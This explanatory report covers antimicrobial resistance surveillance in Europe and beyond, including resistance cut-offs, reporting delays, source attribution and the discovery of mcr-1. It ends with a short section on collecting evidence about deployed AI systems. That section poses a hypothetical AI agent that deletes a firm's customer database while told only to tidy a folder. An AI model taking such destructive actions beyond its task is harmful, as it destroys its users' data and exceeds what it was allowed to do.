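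For most of the bacteria, inspectors take gut samples from healthy animals at slaughter. They choose the animals at random, and each slaughterhouse contributes in proportion to the number of animals it handles. If a country needs 170 samples and its three slaughterhouses handle 50%, 30% and 20% of its chickens, they supply 85, 51 and 34 samples. *Salmonella* from poultry instead comes from droppings, dust and swabs that inspectors collect on farms.

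This is active surveillance, so it avoids the main bias in hospital data, where patients are often tested because their treatment has failed. The laboratories are also easier to check. *Trends of antibiotic use and resistance in livestock from 2014 to 2024* reports that Germany's federal states send the bacteria themselves to national reference laboratories, which test them for resistance, whereas EARS-Net receives only results.

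The *Salmonella* data on people still come only from patients whom a doctor tested, and the results for 2024 cover about a quarter of confirmed cases. ECDC leaves out patients known to have caught the infection abroad, because it wants to compare domestic infections with domestic animals and food. But it has no travel information for 40% of the tested isolates and keeps nearly all of these in the analysis, so some infections counted as domestic must have been caught abroad.

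### Two definitions of resistance

Animal reports also use the *epidemiological cut-off*, rather than the clinical breakpoint, as the limit for resistance. This cut-off separates normal bacteria from those that have acquired some resistance, whether or not treatment would fail. To find it, EUCAST plots the MICs of many isolates of one species. Normal isolates, called the *wild type*, form a hump at low MICs, and the cut-off lies at its upper edge. Unlike a breakpoint, the cut-off doesn't depend on the dose or the patient.

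For *E. coli* and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, EUCAST's epidemiological cut-off is 0.06 mg/L. Its clinical breakpoints for most infections are much higher, with S up to 0.25 mg/L and R above 0.5. An isolate with an MIC of 0.25 mg/L is therefore resistant in an animal report and susceptible in a hospital report. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 isolates:

| Ciprofloxacin MIC (mg/L) | Isolates | Animal report | Hospital report |
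|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 or less | 850 | Not resistant | S |
| 0.12 or 0.25 | 90 | Resistant | S |
| 0.5 | 10 | Resistant | I |
| 1 or more | 50 | Resistant | R |

An animal report would give 15% resistance and a hospital report 5% for the same bacteria, because the two use different limits. Each limit is right for its purpose. *E. coli* usually becomes highly resistant to ciprofloxacin through several mutations, and the first may raise the MIC only to about 0.25 mg/L. A doctor can still use the drug against such a strain, but an epidemiologist wants to know that it is one step closer to clinical resistance.

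The gap between the two limits depends on the species and the drug. For ciprofloxacin in *Salmonella*, EUCAST sets the clinical breakpoint at the cut-off, 0.06 mg/L, because patients with serious infections respond poorly above that level. For meropenem, the clinical breakpoint is 16 times the cut-off. Five of the 27 EU countries that reported human data for 2024 used this higher limit, so they could have missed early signs of carbapenem resistance.

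In the joint report, EFSA and ECDC apply epidemiological cut-offs to human isolates wherever they can. If a country sends only the letters S, I or R, they count I and R together. That would exaggerate resistance in a hospital report, but the aim here is to detect any departure from the wild type. The shortcut works poorly for the 1,000 *E. coli* isolates above, where it would give 6%, still far below 15%. It works much better for *Campylobacter*, another gut bacterium, because its clinical breakpoints and cut-offs are almost identical.

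Cut-offs can also mislead. EU rules recently lowered the cut-off for tigecycline, a last-resort antibiotic, from 1 to 0.5 mg/L. Most of the *Salmonella* isolates that now count as resistant have an MIC of 1 mg/L and would previously have counted as susceptible. Some types of *Salmonella* also naturally tolerate more colistin than others. In 2024, 68% of human isolates of the Dublin type were above the colistin cut-off, yet none of the 1,590 human *Salmonella* isolates that five countries sequenced carried a gene or mutation known to cause colistin resistance.

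### Different bacteria, drugs and units

*E. coli* is the only species that both EARS-Net and the compulsory animal monitoring cover. EARS-Net uses isolates from patients' blood, while the animal monitoring uses isolates from the guts of healthy animals. Countries must also test *Salmonella* and two species of *Campylobacter* from animals, and ECDC compares the results with data on human infections from a separate network. Monitoring of MRSA and enterococci in animals is voluntary, and three to nine countries report enterococci, depending on the animal. The animal monitoring list does not include *K. pneumoniae*, whose carbapenem resistance has risen quickly in European hospitals.

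Veterinary laboratories test every isolate against a fixed set of drugs. The set includes some that farmers are not allowed to use, such as carbapenems, because resistance to them would threaten people. Laboratories that test human samples often use fewer drugs, so EFSA and ECDC could check only 10,511 human *Salmonella* isolates for resistance to three or more kinds of drug, although they had ciprofloxacin results for nearly twice as many.

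Human and animal data on antibiotic use don't match either. Health agencies count *defined daily doses*, each being the typical amount an adult takes per day for the drug's main purpose. Denmark used 16.27 doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day in 2024, according to Statens Serum Institut's *DANMAP 2024* (2025). Veterinary agencies can't easily do this because a cow needs far more of a drug than a chicken, so they divide the weight of the antibiotics sold by the estimated weight of the animals.

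Analysts can convert human doses into milligrams per kilogram, but the result depends on which drugs people take. Suppose 1,000 people, who weigh 60 kg on average, take 16 doses a day between them:

- If a dose weighs 1.5 g: 16 × 365 × 1.5 g / 60,000 kg = 146 mg/kg
- If a dose weighs 0.5 g: 16 × 365 × 0.5 g / 60,000 kg = 49 mg/kg

The number of treatments is the same in both cases. A country whose farmers switched to a stronger drug could likewise report a large fall in use without treating fewer animals.

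### Reading human and animal reports side by side

The simplest way to join the data is to print the human and animal results in one report, with definitions as similar as possible, and let the reader compare them. EFSA and ECDC do this every year. Their latest figures for ciprofloxacin show why a comparison of totals isn't enough. *Salmonella* has many subtypes, called serovars, and one of the most resistant in poultry is Infantis:

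| Source | Ciprofloxacin resistance, all *Salmonella* | Ciprofloxacin resistance, Infantis only |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2024 | 21.4% | 37.4% |
| Laying hens, 2024 | 22.0% | 31.7% |
| Turkeys, 2024 | 32.7% | 82.5% |
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat), 2024 | 49.7% | 93.4% |
| Calves, 2023 | 16.3% | – |
| Pigs, 2023 | 14.9% | – |

The totals for people and laying hens are almost equal, but this alone is weak evidence that people catch resistant *Salmonella* from eggs. A mixture of infections from broilers and pigs could produce the same 21%. The high total for broilers also comes largely from one serovar, Infantis, which makes up about a third of broiler isolates and roughly 60% of the resistant ones, but only 6% of human isolates.

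Comparing the same serovar in people and animals gives better evidence. Enteritidis is the most common serovar in both people and laying hens. In people, its resistance to ciprofloxacin rose in 15 countries between 2014 and 2024, and EFSA and ECDC describe similar levels in hens. Data on Infantis also suggest a link with poultry. Italy reported 11 broiler isolates that carried a gene for cephalosporin resistance, and 14 human isolates of Infantis, nine of them Italian, carried the same gene.

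Routine monitoring can miss rare resistance because the laboratory picks only one *E. coli* colony from each sample, without selecting for resistance. If 1% of an animal's *E. coli* make a carbapenemase, the laboratory has a 1% chance of picking one that does. EU countries therefore also spread samples on selective plates, which contain an antibiotic so that only resistant bacteria grow. In 2023 and 2024, none of the routine *E. coli* isolates resisted meropenem, but DNA sequencing of *E. coli* from the whole programme identified 70 with carbapenemase genes. Nearly all of these came from the selective plates, and most were from pigs.

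ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in foodborne bacteria remains a public health concern in Europe* says that detections of carbapenem-resistant bacteria are increasing and that their sources need investigation. Farmers are not allowed to give carbapenems to food animals, so the bacteria may have come from people or spread through the use of other drugs. Other drugs can have this effect because a plasmid can carry several resistance genes, and using any one of the corresponding antibiotics then helps all of those genes spread.

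The long-term trend in farm animals is more encouraging. EFSA and ECDC track the share of *E. coli* from animals that is susceptible to every drug tested. Over ten years, this share rose significantly in 11 EU countries and fell significantly in none. The improvement has recently levelled off across the EU, but a few years of data are not enough to tell whether it has stopped.

### Analysing use and resistance together

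In a separate series of EU reports called JIACRA, ECDC, EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) try to test whether antibiotic use on farms affects resistance in people. Side-by-side reports don't address this question. The agencies combine data from five monitoring networks on use and resistance. The fourth report, *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food-producing animals* (2024), concentrates on 2019 to 2021, and a fifth was planned for 2026.

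The analysts first convert human and animal use into milligrams per kilogram. In 2021, people in the EU and neighbouring countries used 125.0 mg/kg and food animals 92.6 mg/kg. They then look for associations between use and resistance across countries with logistic regression:

- log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × use

Here p is the resistance percentage, and b measures how strongly resistance rises with use. If 20% of *E. coli* are resistant in a country that uses 50 mg/kg, and 40% in one that uses 150 mg/kg, the odds of resistance are 0.25 in the first country and 0.67 in the second. An extra 100 mg/kg is therefore associated with 2.7 times the odds. Another type of model estimates several links together, from use on farms to resistance in animals and from resistance in animals to resistance in people. It also includes human use.

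EIN Presswire's *Multi-agency report highlights importance of reducing antibiotic use*, which carries the agencies' announcement, lists the main associations between antibiotic use and resistance. In people, use of carbapenems, newer cephalosporins and quinolones (the group that includes ciprofloxacin) is associated with resistance to the same drugs in *E. coli*. On farms, use of quinolones, tetracyclines and two other groups is associated with resistance in *E. coli* from animals. The link from resistant bacteria in animals to those in people is clearest for *Campylobacter*.

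These associations can't prove causation. Countries that use few antibiotics on farms also tend to use few in hospitals, and often have good infection control. With about 30 countries, a model can't easily separate these influences. The data also don't show whether the people with resistant infections ate meat from the farms that used the drugs, and many of them ate imported meat.

Changes within a country are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because a country's climate, diet and hospitals change more slowly than its farm policy. *Analysis of sales of antimicrobials used in veterinary medicine in Poland* reports that antimicrobial use in food animals fell by 44% across the JIACRA countries between 2014 and 2021, while human use stayed about the same. Many countries that cut their use also found more *E. coli* that were susceptible to all the antimicrobials tested. *UK-VARSS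 2024 Highlights* reports that UK sales for food animals dropped from 36.0 mg/kg in 2014 to 15.6 mg/kg in 2024, and that resistance fell afterwards.

There is fairly good evidence that using fewer antimicrobials on farms reduces resistance there, at least in *E. coli*. For *Salmonella* the association is inconsistent, perhaps because there are few isolates from many serovars. The effect on people is harder to establish. EMA's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* reports a small increase in veterinary sales for 2024, which the farming news site 3tres3 (2025) puts at 5% for food animals. If resistance on farms starts to rise again in the next few years, the argument that use drives it will be stronger.

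### One indicator measured everywhere

Most countries can't afford a system like the EU's. In 2017 WHO developed a simpler one, called Tricycle, which tests people, poultry and water for *E. coli* that makes *extended-spectrum beta-lactamases* (ESBLs), enzymes that destroy third-generation cephalosporins. RIVM's *Tricycle protocol global One Health Surveillance* explains that the designers, including RIVM experts, chose a single indicator to keep the work simple and efficient.

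A laboratory spreads each sample on a plate containing a cephalosporin, checks whether *E. coli* grows, and then confirms that the bacteria make an ESBL. The method is the same for stool samples, chicken guts and river water, so the results are much easier to compare than the EU's. The protocol covers both bloodstream infections and healthy carriers, and its water samples include sewage and slaughterhouse waste.

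*Implementation of the WHO Tricycle protocol for surveillance* (2024) reports a trial in Madagascar that found ESBL-producing *E. coli* in 30% of pregnant women, 57% of chickens and 100% of surface waters. The figure for women doesn't depend on whether a doctor suspects an infection, so it avoids the bias towards severe cases. But it measures carriage, and most carriers never fall ill from the bacteria. Pregnant women may also differ from men, children and people who live far from a clinic.

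The 100% for water contains little information, because almost any river downstream of a town will test positive, even if carriage falls by half. If 30% of people carry the bacteria, waste from ten people has a 97% chance of including some from at least one carrier (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The number of resistant *E. coli* per litre and their share of all *E. coli* in the water are more informative because they can rise and fall.

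Even perfect Tricycle data would not show which way the bacteria spread. Chickens in Madagascar carry them more often than women do, which is consistent with spread from chickens to people, but heavy antibiotic use in poultry and poor sanitation among people could produce the same figures without it. The Madagascar team therefore also compared the bacteria's DNA to look for movement between the three sectors.

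Tricycle also can't detect resistance it wasn't designed for, so a country could have stable ESBL results while carbapenem resistance spread through its hospitals. However, Tricycle's simplicity has helped countries adopt it. WHO's *One Health* lists nine countries that have piloted the protocol, including Ghana, India and Indonesia, and five more that are introducing it. They can send their results to a GLASS module.

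### Denmark's DANMAP

Denmark has joined human, animal and food data for longer than almost any other country. Its programme, DANMAP, began in 1995 and has published yearly reports since 1997 (Baggesen, 2024, *DANMAP with highlights 2023*). The National Food Institute runs it with Statens Serum Institut, the national institute for infectious diseases. The programme collects bacteria from patients, healthy and sick animals, and meat, along with data on antibiotic use in people and animals.

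Denmark's 1995 ban on avoparcin is an unusually clear early case. Farmers had been adding the drug, a close relative of the important hospital antibiotic vancomycin, to feed to make animals grow faster. Aarestrup, Seyfarth and colleagues reported in 2001 that resistance to this group of drugs in *E. faecium* from broilers then fell from 73% to 6% within five years.

In pigs, vancomycin resistance stayed at about 20% after the ban. It dropped to 6% only after farmers also cut back on tylosin, an unrelated antibiotic. The bacteria in pigs carried the resistance genes for both drugs together, so tylosin use had maintained the vancomycin resistance. Without data on the use of both drugs and on the same bacteria year after year, the Danes would probably have concluded that the ban had failed in pigs.

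DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) discusses a resistance found in *E. coli* from imported chicken. Since 2023, DANMAP has also checked whether *E. coli* with this resistance from animals and meat cause bloodstream infections in Denmark, and it has found no clear evidence that they do. Low resistance in Denmark's own chicken meat makes such a result more likely, and countries with more resistant meat could have a bigger problem.

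### Global data on farms

Two international agencies collect the farm data that GLASS lacks. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) runs ANIMUSE, a database of antimicrobial use in animals. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) runs InFARM, which collects resistance results from animals and food. ANIMUSE grew out of yearly surveys that WOAH began in 2015, while FAO made its first open call for InFARM data only in 2024.

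ANIMUSE can therefore already show trends. Innovation News Network's *Global drop in antimicrobial use in animals finds WOAH report* covers WOAH's finding that use fell worldwide by 5% between 2020 and 2022, measured in milligrams per kilogram. Many countries base their reports on sales or imports, which don't show which animals received the drugs or why. A fall in sales could also mean that more farmers bought from illegal sellers.

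InFARM doesn't yet have a long enough series to show global trends, and many countries have no regular animal monitoring to report. Data on antimicrobial use and resistance sit in separate databases, so an analyst can compare them for, say, Kenyan chickens only if both happen to cover the same animals and years. The *2025 narrative report* (2026) of the AMR MPTF, the UN fund that finances joint work on resistance, lists a Global Integrated System for Surveillance. The system is meant to bring together data on people, animals and food, but a shared website can't fill the gaps where nobody has taken samples.

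### How much human resistance comes from farms

There are few estimates of how much of the resistance in human infections comes from farms. Emes, Belay and Knight (2024) note in *The contribution of animal antibiotic use to antibiotic resistance in human infections* that few studies have measured how strongly antibiotic use in animals is associated with resistance in people. One approach, *source attribution*, compares the types of bacteria or resistance genes found in people with those found in each possible source.

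Suppose one ESBL gene accounts for 80% of ESBL-producing *E. coli* in chickens but only 10% of those that spread purely between people. If the gene accounts for 24% in the general population, and s is the share that comes from chickens, then:

- 0.80 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s) = 0.24
- s = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%

The method needs good samples from every important source. If turkeys carry the same gene as chickens but nobody tested them, the calculation would attribute infections that came from turkeys to chickens.

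Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2019) used a more elaborate model to estimate where people in the Netherlands get ESBL-producing *E. coli* and a related type. They combined gene types from people, animals, food and the environment with estimates of how often people are exposed to each:

| Source | Estimated share of carriage in the Dutch community |
|---|---|
| Other people in the community | 60.1% |
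| Food | 18.9% |
| Pets | 7.9% |
| People in high-risk groups, such as farm workers | 6.9% |
| Contact with farm animals | 3.6% |
| Swimming water and wild birds | 2.6% |

Food and farm animals together account for just over a fifth, but the plausible range for food alone runs from 7% to 38%. The table also attributes each case only to its immediate source. If a man catches a strain from chicken and passes it to his wife, who passes it to their son, the method attributes one case to food and two to people, although none would have happened without the chicken. The Dutch model suggested that spread between people alone would not be enough to sustain these bacteria in the community.

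Comparing whole genomes can show whether two strains share a recent ancestor. Ludden, Raven and colleagues (2019) compared 431 *E. coli* from livestock farms and meat in the east of England with 1,517 from British patients with bloodstream infections. The human and livestock strains were genetically distinct, and the two groups shared few of the mobile pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes. Day, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) found that one family of strains, ST131, caused 64% of the British bloodstream infections with ESBL-producing *E. coli* that they examined, but was rare in food and farm animals.

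These results are strong evidence against frequent, recent spread of *E. coli* from British farms to patients' blood. They are weaker evidence about genes, because a plasmid can carry a gene from an animal strain to a human one and then change, which makes it hard to track with most sequencing methods. They also can't rule out that a resistance gene first reached people from animals decades ago. The colistin resistance gene *mcr-1* probably reached people this way more recently. The woman most likely caught her strain from another person, even if its resistance gene once passed through a farm.

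People catch *Campylobacter* mainly from poultry and other animals and seldom pass it on, so its resistance has usually developed before it reaches the patient. In 2024, between 33% and 97% of human isolates of the main species resisted ciprofloxacin, depending on the country. EFSA and ECDC no longer recommend fluoroquinolones, the group of drugs that includes ciprofloxacin, for treating it. Most *Salmonella* infections in Europe also start with food, although some people catch it while travelling or from other people.

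MRSA has both hospital and farm strains. One family of strains, CC398, dominates the MRSA that countries report from animals and food. It can infect farmers and their families, but other strains cause most hospital infections. The EU began a survey of MRSA in pigs in 2025, its first since a 2008 survey of breeding pigs, because voluntary reporting was too patchy to compare countries.

Farms probably contribute least to the spread of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae*, which passes mainly between hospital patients, and of gonorrhoea, which passes only between people. Banning an antibiotic in poultry could therefore make *Campylobacter* infections easier to treat within a few years but have almost no effect on carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae*, the resistance that worries European hospitals most.

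## How quickly the networks detect a change

The woman's doctor learns within a couple of days that her *E. coli* is resistant to cephalosporins. A health ministry that relies on EARS-Net waits more than a year and a half for the European total that includes her infection, and WHO's global estimates take even longer.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the hospital took her blood on 4 March 2024. The dates that ECDC gives for that year's data produce this timeline:

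| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders a blood culture | 4 March 2024 | – |
| Laboratory reports resistance | about 6 March 2024 | 2 days |
| Reporting year ends | 31 December 2024 | 10 months |
| ECDC extracts all countries' data | 19 August 2025 | 7½ months |
| ECDC publishes the results | November 2025 | 3 months |

The total is about 20 months. An infection on 1 January would have waited nearly 23 months and one on 31 December about 11.

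Half of the woman's delay comes from the yearly cycle. ECDC's *Reporting protocol for antimicrobial resistance (AMR)* sets one data call a year, so her record has to wait until 2025. National institutes then collect files from their laboratories, check them and correct mistakes. An EU total also needs data from every large country, so one slow institute can delay it.

The last three months include the analysis and possibly some waiting, because ECDC times its announcements for European Antibiotic Awareness Day on 18 November, as it did with *Urgent action needed to safeguard the effectiveness of antibiotics* (2026). Peer review adds very little time. The journal *Eurosurveillance* received *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* on 12 November 2026 and accepted it six days later.

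WHO's latest global estimates, published in October 2025, describe 2023, so an infection from March 2023 took 31 months to appear. WHO has to wait for data from many more countries, gets the EARS-Net data only after ECDC and its own European office have handled them, and then has to fit a statistical model. If imipenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections kept rising by WHO's estimate of 15.3% a year, it was already about 23% when WHO published the figure of 16.7%. The delay did much less harm for cephalosporin resistance in *E. coli*, which was stable worldwide.

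ECDC could cut the wait by collecting data every quarter. But national institutes would have to do their checks four times a year, and many of the results would be too erratic to use. A country with 40 resistant infections a year has about ten a quarter, and chance alone can easily move that number between 4 and 16.

### What the EU figures detect well

Pooled data are good at detecting large changes that build up over several years. The figures that ECDC published in November 2026 extend the EU's three target indicators to 2025. The table shows infections per 100,000 people, with ECDC's earlier report as the source up to 2023 and UA.News for the last two years:

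| Bloodstream infections | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* | 2.18 | 2.37 | 2.72 | 2.66 | 3.39 | 3.50 | 3.75 | +72% |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* | 10.42 | 8.38 | 7.32 | 8.26 | 9.43 | 11.08 | 12.13 | +16.4% |
| MRSA | 5.63 | 4.73 | 4.26 | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.50 | 4.56 | −19% |

HeadTopics' *EU Antimicrobial Targets Missed as Drug-Resistant Infections Surge* reports that the *K. pneumoniae* rise is statistically significant. The 2025 rate corresponds to nearly 17,000 infections across the EU.

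EARS-Net data can also separate two causes of the rise. Between 2020 and 2024, *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections, resistant or not, became 32% more common in the EARS-Net countries. The carbapenem-resistant share rose from 10.0% to 11.3%, a relative rise of 13%. Multiplying the two (1.32 × 1.13) gives 1.49, close to the observed 48% rise in carbapenem-resistant infections. Most of the increase therefore came from more *K. pneumoniae* infections overall. ECDC suggests that Europe has more people vulnerable to severe infections, for example through ageing and invasive treatments, but taking more blood cultures would also raise the number of recorded infections.

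The rise in the share is harder to explain by testing. ECDC also found it when it used only the 791 laboratories that had reported in all five years, out of the 1,993 that reported for 2024.

For *E. coli*, the comparison with 2019 hid the fact that incidence had started to rise again. When the 2022 data came out, Times of Malta's *Reducing antibiotic resistance* reported a 16.8% fall since 2019 and said that the EU had already met its target. That was true of 2022, but ECDC's current figures show a 13% rise from 2021 to 2022. The low values coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed both how infections spread and how hospitals worked. Comparing 2022 with 2021 would have given readers more reason to doubt that the fall would last.

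MRSA may be at a similar point. According to Europa Press's *Se necesitan medidas urgentes para salvaguardar la eficacia de los antibióticos*, two years of increases now threaten the progress made since 2019. Incidence has risen by about 0.1 a year since 2023, and at that pace it would pass the target of 4.79 around 2028.

### How much the figures change after publication

A fast figure is of little use if later corrections reverse it. ECDC's first values for 2024 held up very well, but its first values for 2023 did not:

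| Indicator | Year | First published | One year later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 2023 | 10.35 | 9.43 | −8.9% |
| MRSA | 2023 | 4.64 | 4.37 | −5.8% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 2023 | 3.97 | 3.39 | −14.6% |
| *E. coli* | 2024 | 11.03 | 11.08 | +0.5% |
| MRSA | 2024 | 4.48 | 4.50 | +0.4% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 2024 | 3.51 | 3.50 | −0.3% |

The missing French data account for nearly all of the difference between the two years. ECDC first published the 2023 EU figures without France and added its estimates for the country a year later. France has very little carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae*, about 0.16 per 100,000 if we take the midpoint of its 2022 and 2024 rates. France has 15% of the EU's population, so adding it to the original rate of 3.97 gives 0.85 × 3.97 + 0.15 × 0.16 = 3.40, close to the revised value of 3.39.

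The French gap also affected the assessment of *E. coli*. In November 2024 ECDC reported that incidence in 2023 was 3.6% below 2019, well short of the target of a 10% reduction. With France included, the reduction was 9.5%, almost on target. By the time ECDC published that figure, incidence in 2024 had already risen far above the target.

Times of Malta reported that carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* rose by almost 50% between 2019 and 2022, but the values in ECDC's report of November 2025 imply a rise of 22%. The reason for the revision is unclear, though countries may have resubmitted data or changed their estimates of population coverage. Both sets of figures show an increase, so the first was good enough to justify action, but not to judge the size of the increase.

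### What the yearly totals miss

A sharp rise in a small country barely affects the European figure. In Lithuania, where the laboratories cover the whole population, the incidence of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* in blood rose from 0.11 per 100,000 in 2022 (about 3 patients) to 0.73 in 2023 (about 21) and 2.39 in 2024 (about 69). The last increase, of about 48 patients, added only 0.01 per 100,000 to the EU incidence.

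ECDC publishes figures for each country, but they too arrive late. When Lithuania's figure for 2022 came out in November 2023, about seven times as many patients were falling ill as in 2022. ECDC's trend test also missed the rise, because it looks for a steady trend over six years and Lithuania's incidence had fallen from 2019 to 2022 before rising sharply. The national total also doesn't show whether cases come from an outbreak in one hospital or are scattered around the country.

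A few countries can dominate the European trend. ECDC estimates that the EU had 6,017 more carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections in 2024 than in 2019. Romania accounts for 2,492 of these and Poland for 1,361, which is nearly two-thirds of the increase from countries with about an eighth of the population. Because surveillance covers a small share of the population in both countries, most of those infections are extrapolated. The upward trend is still secure, because 18 EU countries had a statistically significant increase.

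EARS-Net cannot detect a new threat in a species outside its list of eight. One such species is *Providencia stuartii*, a gut bacterium that can cause infections in hospital patients. It is naturally resistant to colistin, one of the last drugs doctors can try when carbapenems fail. Some strains in Romanian hospitals have also acquired NDM-1, an enzyme that breaks down carbapenems, which leaves very few treatment options. ECDC's genetic surveillance network, EURGen-Net, investigated the strains separately in 2024 and concluded that the EU and neighbouring countries needed systematic surveillance of carbapenem-resistant *P. stuartii*.

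Routine records can also leave out the likely cause of a change. EU health officials think transfers of war casualties and other patients from Ukraine since 2022 may have contributed to the spread of carbapenem-resistant bacteria. According to ECDC, EARS-Net data cannot measure the size of this effect.

### How *mcr-1* spread unnoticed

The best-known case of late detection concerns colistin. Doctors largely stopped using this antibiotic decades ago because it can damage the kidneys, then returned to it when carbapenems began to fail. Meanwhile, farmers in many countries gave it to animals in large amounts. Until 2015, the only colistin resistance microbiologists knew of came from changes in a bacterium's own chromosome, which rarely pass to other strains.

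That November, Liu, Wang and colleagues described a colistin resistance gene on a plasmid in *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1 in animals and human beings in China*. Monitoring of Chinese farm animals had shown rising colistin resistance in *E. coli*. When the researchers mixed an isolate from a pig in Shanghai with another strain, the second strain became resistant too. They traced this to a gene that they named *mcr-1*, and then searched for it in bacteria collected since 2011:

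- Animals at slaughter: 166 of 804 (21%)
- Raw meat: 78 of 523 samples (15%)
- Hospital patients with infections: 16 of 1,322 (1%)

Once the gene's sequence was public, other laboratories could look for it in bacteria they already had. Within weeks, Hasman, Hammerum and colleagues (2015) searched about 3,000 bacterial genomes in Danish collections. They found *mcr-1* in *E. coli* from one patient with a bloodstream infection and from five samples of imported chicken, the oldest from 2012. In France, Haenni, Poirel and colleagues (2016) found it in *E. coli* from a calf sampled in 2005.

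The longest record came from China, where Shen, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested 1,611 *E. coli* isolates collected from chickens between 1970 and 2014. Three isolates from the 1980s had the gene. It then appeared only occasionally until 2009, when 5% of isolates carried it, and by 2014 the share was 30%. The gene had therefore been spreading steadily for about six years before anyone identified it.

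The origin of *mcr-1* is less certain. Wang, van Dorp and colleagues (2018) compared 457 genomes carrying the gene and concluded that its worldwide spread goes back to a single event in the mid-2000s, when it became mobile. The isolates from the 1980s don't easily fit this conclusion. The gene may have appeared earlier and died out, or the old samples may be contaminated or mislabelled.

Hospital surveillance had little chance of finding *mcr-1* first. Few hospital laboratories tested *E. coli* for colistin resistance, and the usual paper discs are unreliable for this drug because it spreads poorly through the agar plate. ECDC's yearly report still has no colistin figures for *E. coli*. Even a correct "resistant" result would not have shown that the resistance could move between strains. The discovery depended on researchers who had the bacteria and could experiment on them.

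### Stored bacteria and genomes

A stored isolate lets researchers answer a question nobody had thought of when the patient was ill. EARS-Net receives test results but not the bacteria themselves, so ECDC could not have searched its own database for *mcr-1*. Stored genomes are even quicker to search, because a computer can check thousands of sequences for a new gene without anyone regrowing the bacteria.

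But a collection of stored isolates contains only what somebody chose to keep. If a laboratory saves mainly its most resistant isolates, a new resistance gene will look more common than it is. A collection from one farming region may miss the gene. Stored isolates are therefore better evidence that a gene was present in a given year than of how common it was. Freezers, staff and reliable labels also cost money for years before anyone knows which isolates will matter.

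### Genomic surveys

A planned survey reduces selection bias by asking every hospital to collect isolates by the same rules. The European Survey of Carbapenemase-Producing Enterobacteriaceae (EuSCAPE) did this for six months from November 2013, in 455 hospitals in 36 countries. Each hospital aimed to collect its first ten carbapenem-resistant isolates of *K. pneumoniae* or *E. coli*, along with susceptible ones for comparison.

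David, Reuter and colleagues then sequenced 1,717 of the *K. pneumoniae* isolates (*Epidemic of carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae in Europe is driven by nosocomial spread*, 2019). When a strain has recently passed from one patient to another, the two patients' isolates have almost identical genomes. The researchers could therefore compare how closely the isolates were related with where the patients had been treated.

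They found that bacteria had probably spread between patients in more than half of the hospitals with carbapenemase-producing isolates. Spread between hospitals was far more common within a country than across borders. Four groups of related strains accounted for 477 of the 682 carbapenemase-producing isolates (70%).

EARS-Net could not have produced this result. Suppose two hospitals each report ten carbapenem-resistant infections. In one hospital, a single strain has spread between patients. In the other, ten patients arrived with ten unrelated strains. EARS-Net's routine records could look the same for both, but the first hospital needs better hygiene and patient isolation, while the second should probably concentrate on screening new arrivals.

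Sequencing does not automatically make surveillance faster. The EuSCAPE isolates were more than five years old when the genomic analysis appeared, so doctors learned much later about spread they might have stopped in 2014. According to dpa-AFX's *ECDC* (2026), ECDC's director, Pamela Rendi-Wagner, argues that faster genomic surveillance now makes it possible to intervene earlier and stop transmission. This is plausible if hospitals sequence isolates continuously and see the results within days or weeks, but a survey every few years is too infrequent to allow early intervention, however detailed it is.

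EURGen-Net continues the work that EuSCAPE began. Europa Press says the network maps where multidrug-resistant strains occur, how closely they are related and which mechanisms make them resistant. Sequencing can also reveal other dangerous traits. ECDC is particularly worried about *K. pneumoniae* strains that combine carbapenem resistance with genes for *hypervirulence*, the ability to cause severe disease even in healthy people. EARS-Net records such a strain as R, the same as any other carbapenem-resistant isolate.

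### Rapid alerts

During an outbreak, a message from one laboratory to another can be more useful than a survey. EpiPulse, the portal that countries use for their yearly uploads, also lets national experts post an unusual finding and ask whether colleagues elsewhere have seen it. Governments have a separate Early Warning and Response System for serious threats that could cross borders. EU law requires them to send an alert within 24 hours of learning of a threat that meets the criteria.

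Alerts are fast because they don't need the denominators and standard definitions that make yearly figures comparable. They show that something has happened, but a country with many alerts may just have better laboratories or officials who are more willing to report. Somebody also has to recognise the finding as unusual. No hospital could have sent an alert about *mcr-1* in 2012, because even if the laboratory had tested colistin, the resistant *E. coli* would have looked like any other resistant strain.

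ECDC combines alerts, genomic data and routine figures in rapid risk assessments. It published its third update on carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria in February 2025, and the EU's Health Security Committee, which brings together national health officials, adopted an opinion on these bacteria that May. Both came out before ECDC had extracted the 2024 EARS-Net data.

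## What evidence about deployed AI systems is collected

Journalists, regulators, developers and a few outside researchers each hold part of the evidence about how deployed AI systems behave, and each group decides for itself what counts as a case. No network like EARS-Net pools this evidence. Most of it concerns large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code. Many of these models now also work as *agents*, which carry out tasks such as editing files or visiting websites without a person approving each step.

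Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes her firm's customer database. She might complain to the developer, call a journalist, or restore a backup and tell nobody. The log of her instructions and the agent's actions is the best record of what went wrong, but only the developer and her firm are likely to have it, and sometimes neither does.

### Public incident collections

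If a newspaper reports the accountant's loss, the case can enter the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs. The database covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a published article, and editors group the reports on each event under one number. By 2026 the database had more than 1,300 incidents. Anyone can read the articles, but they seldom include the logs.

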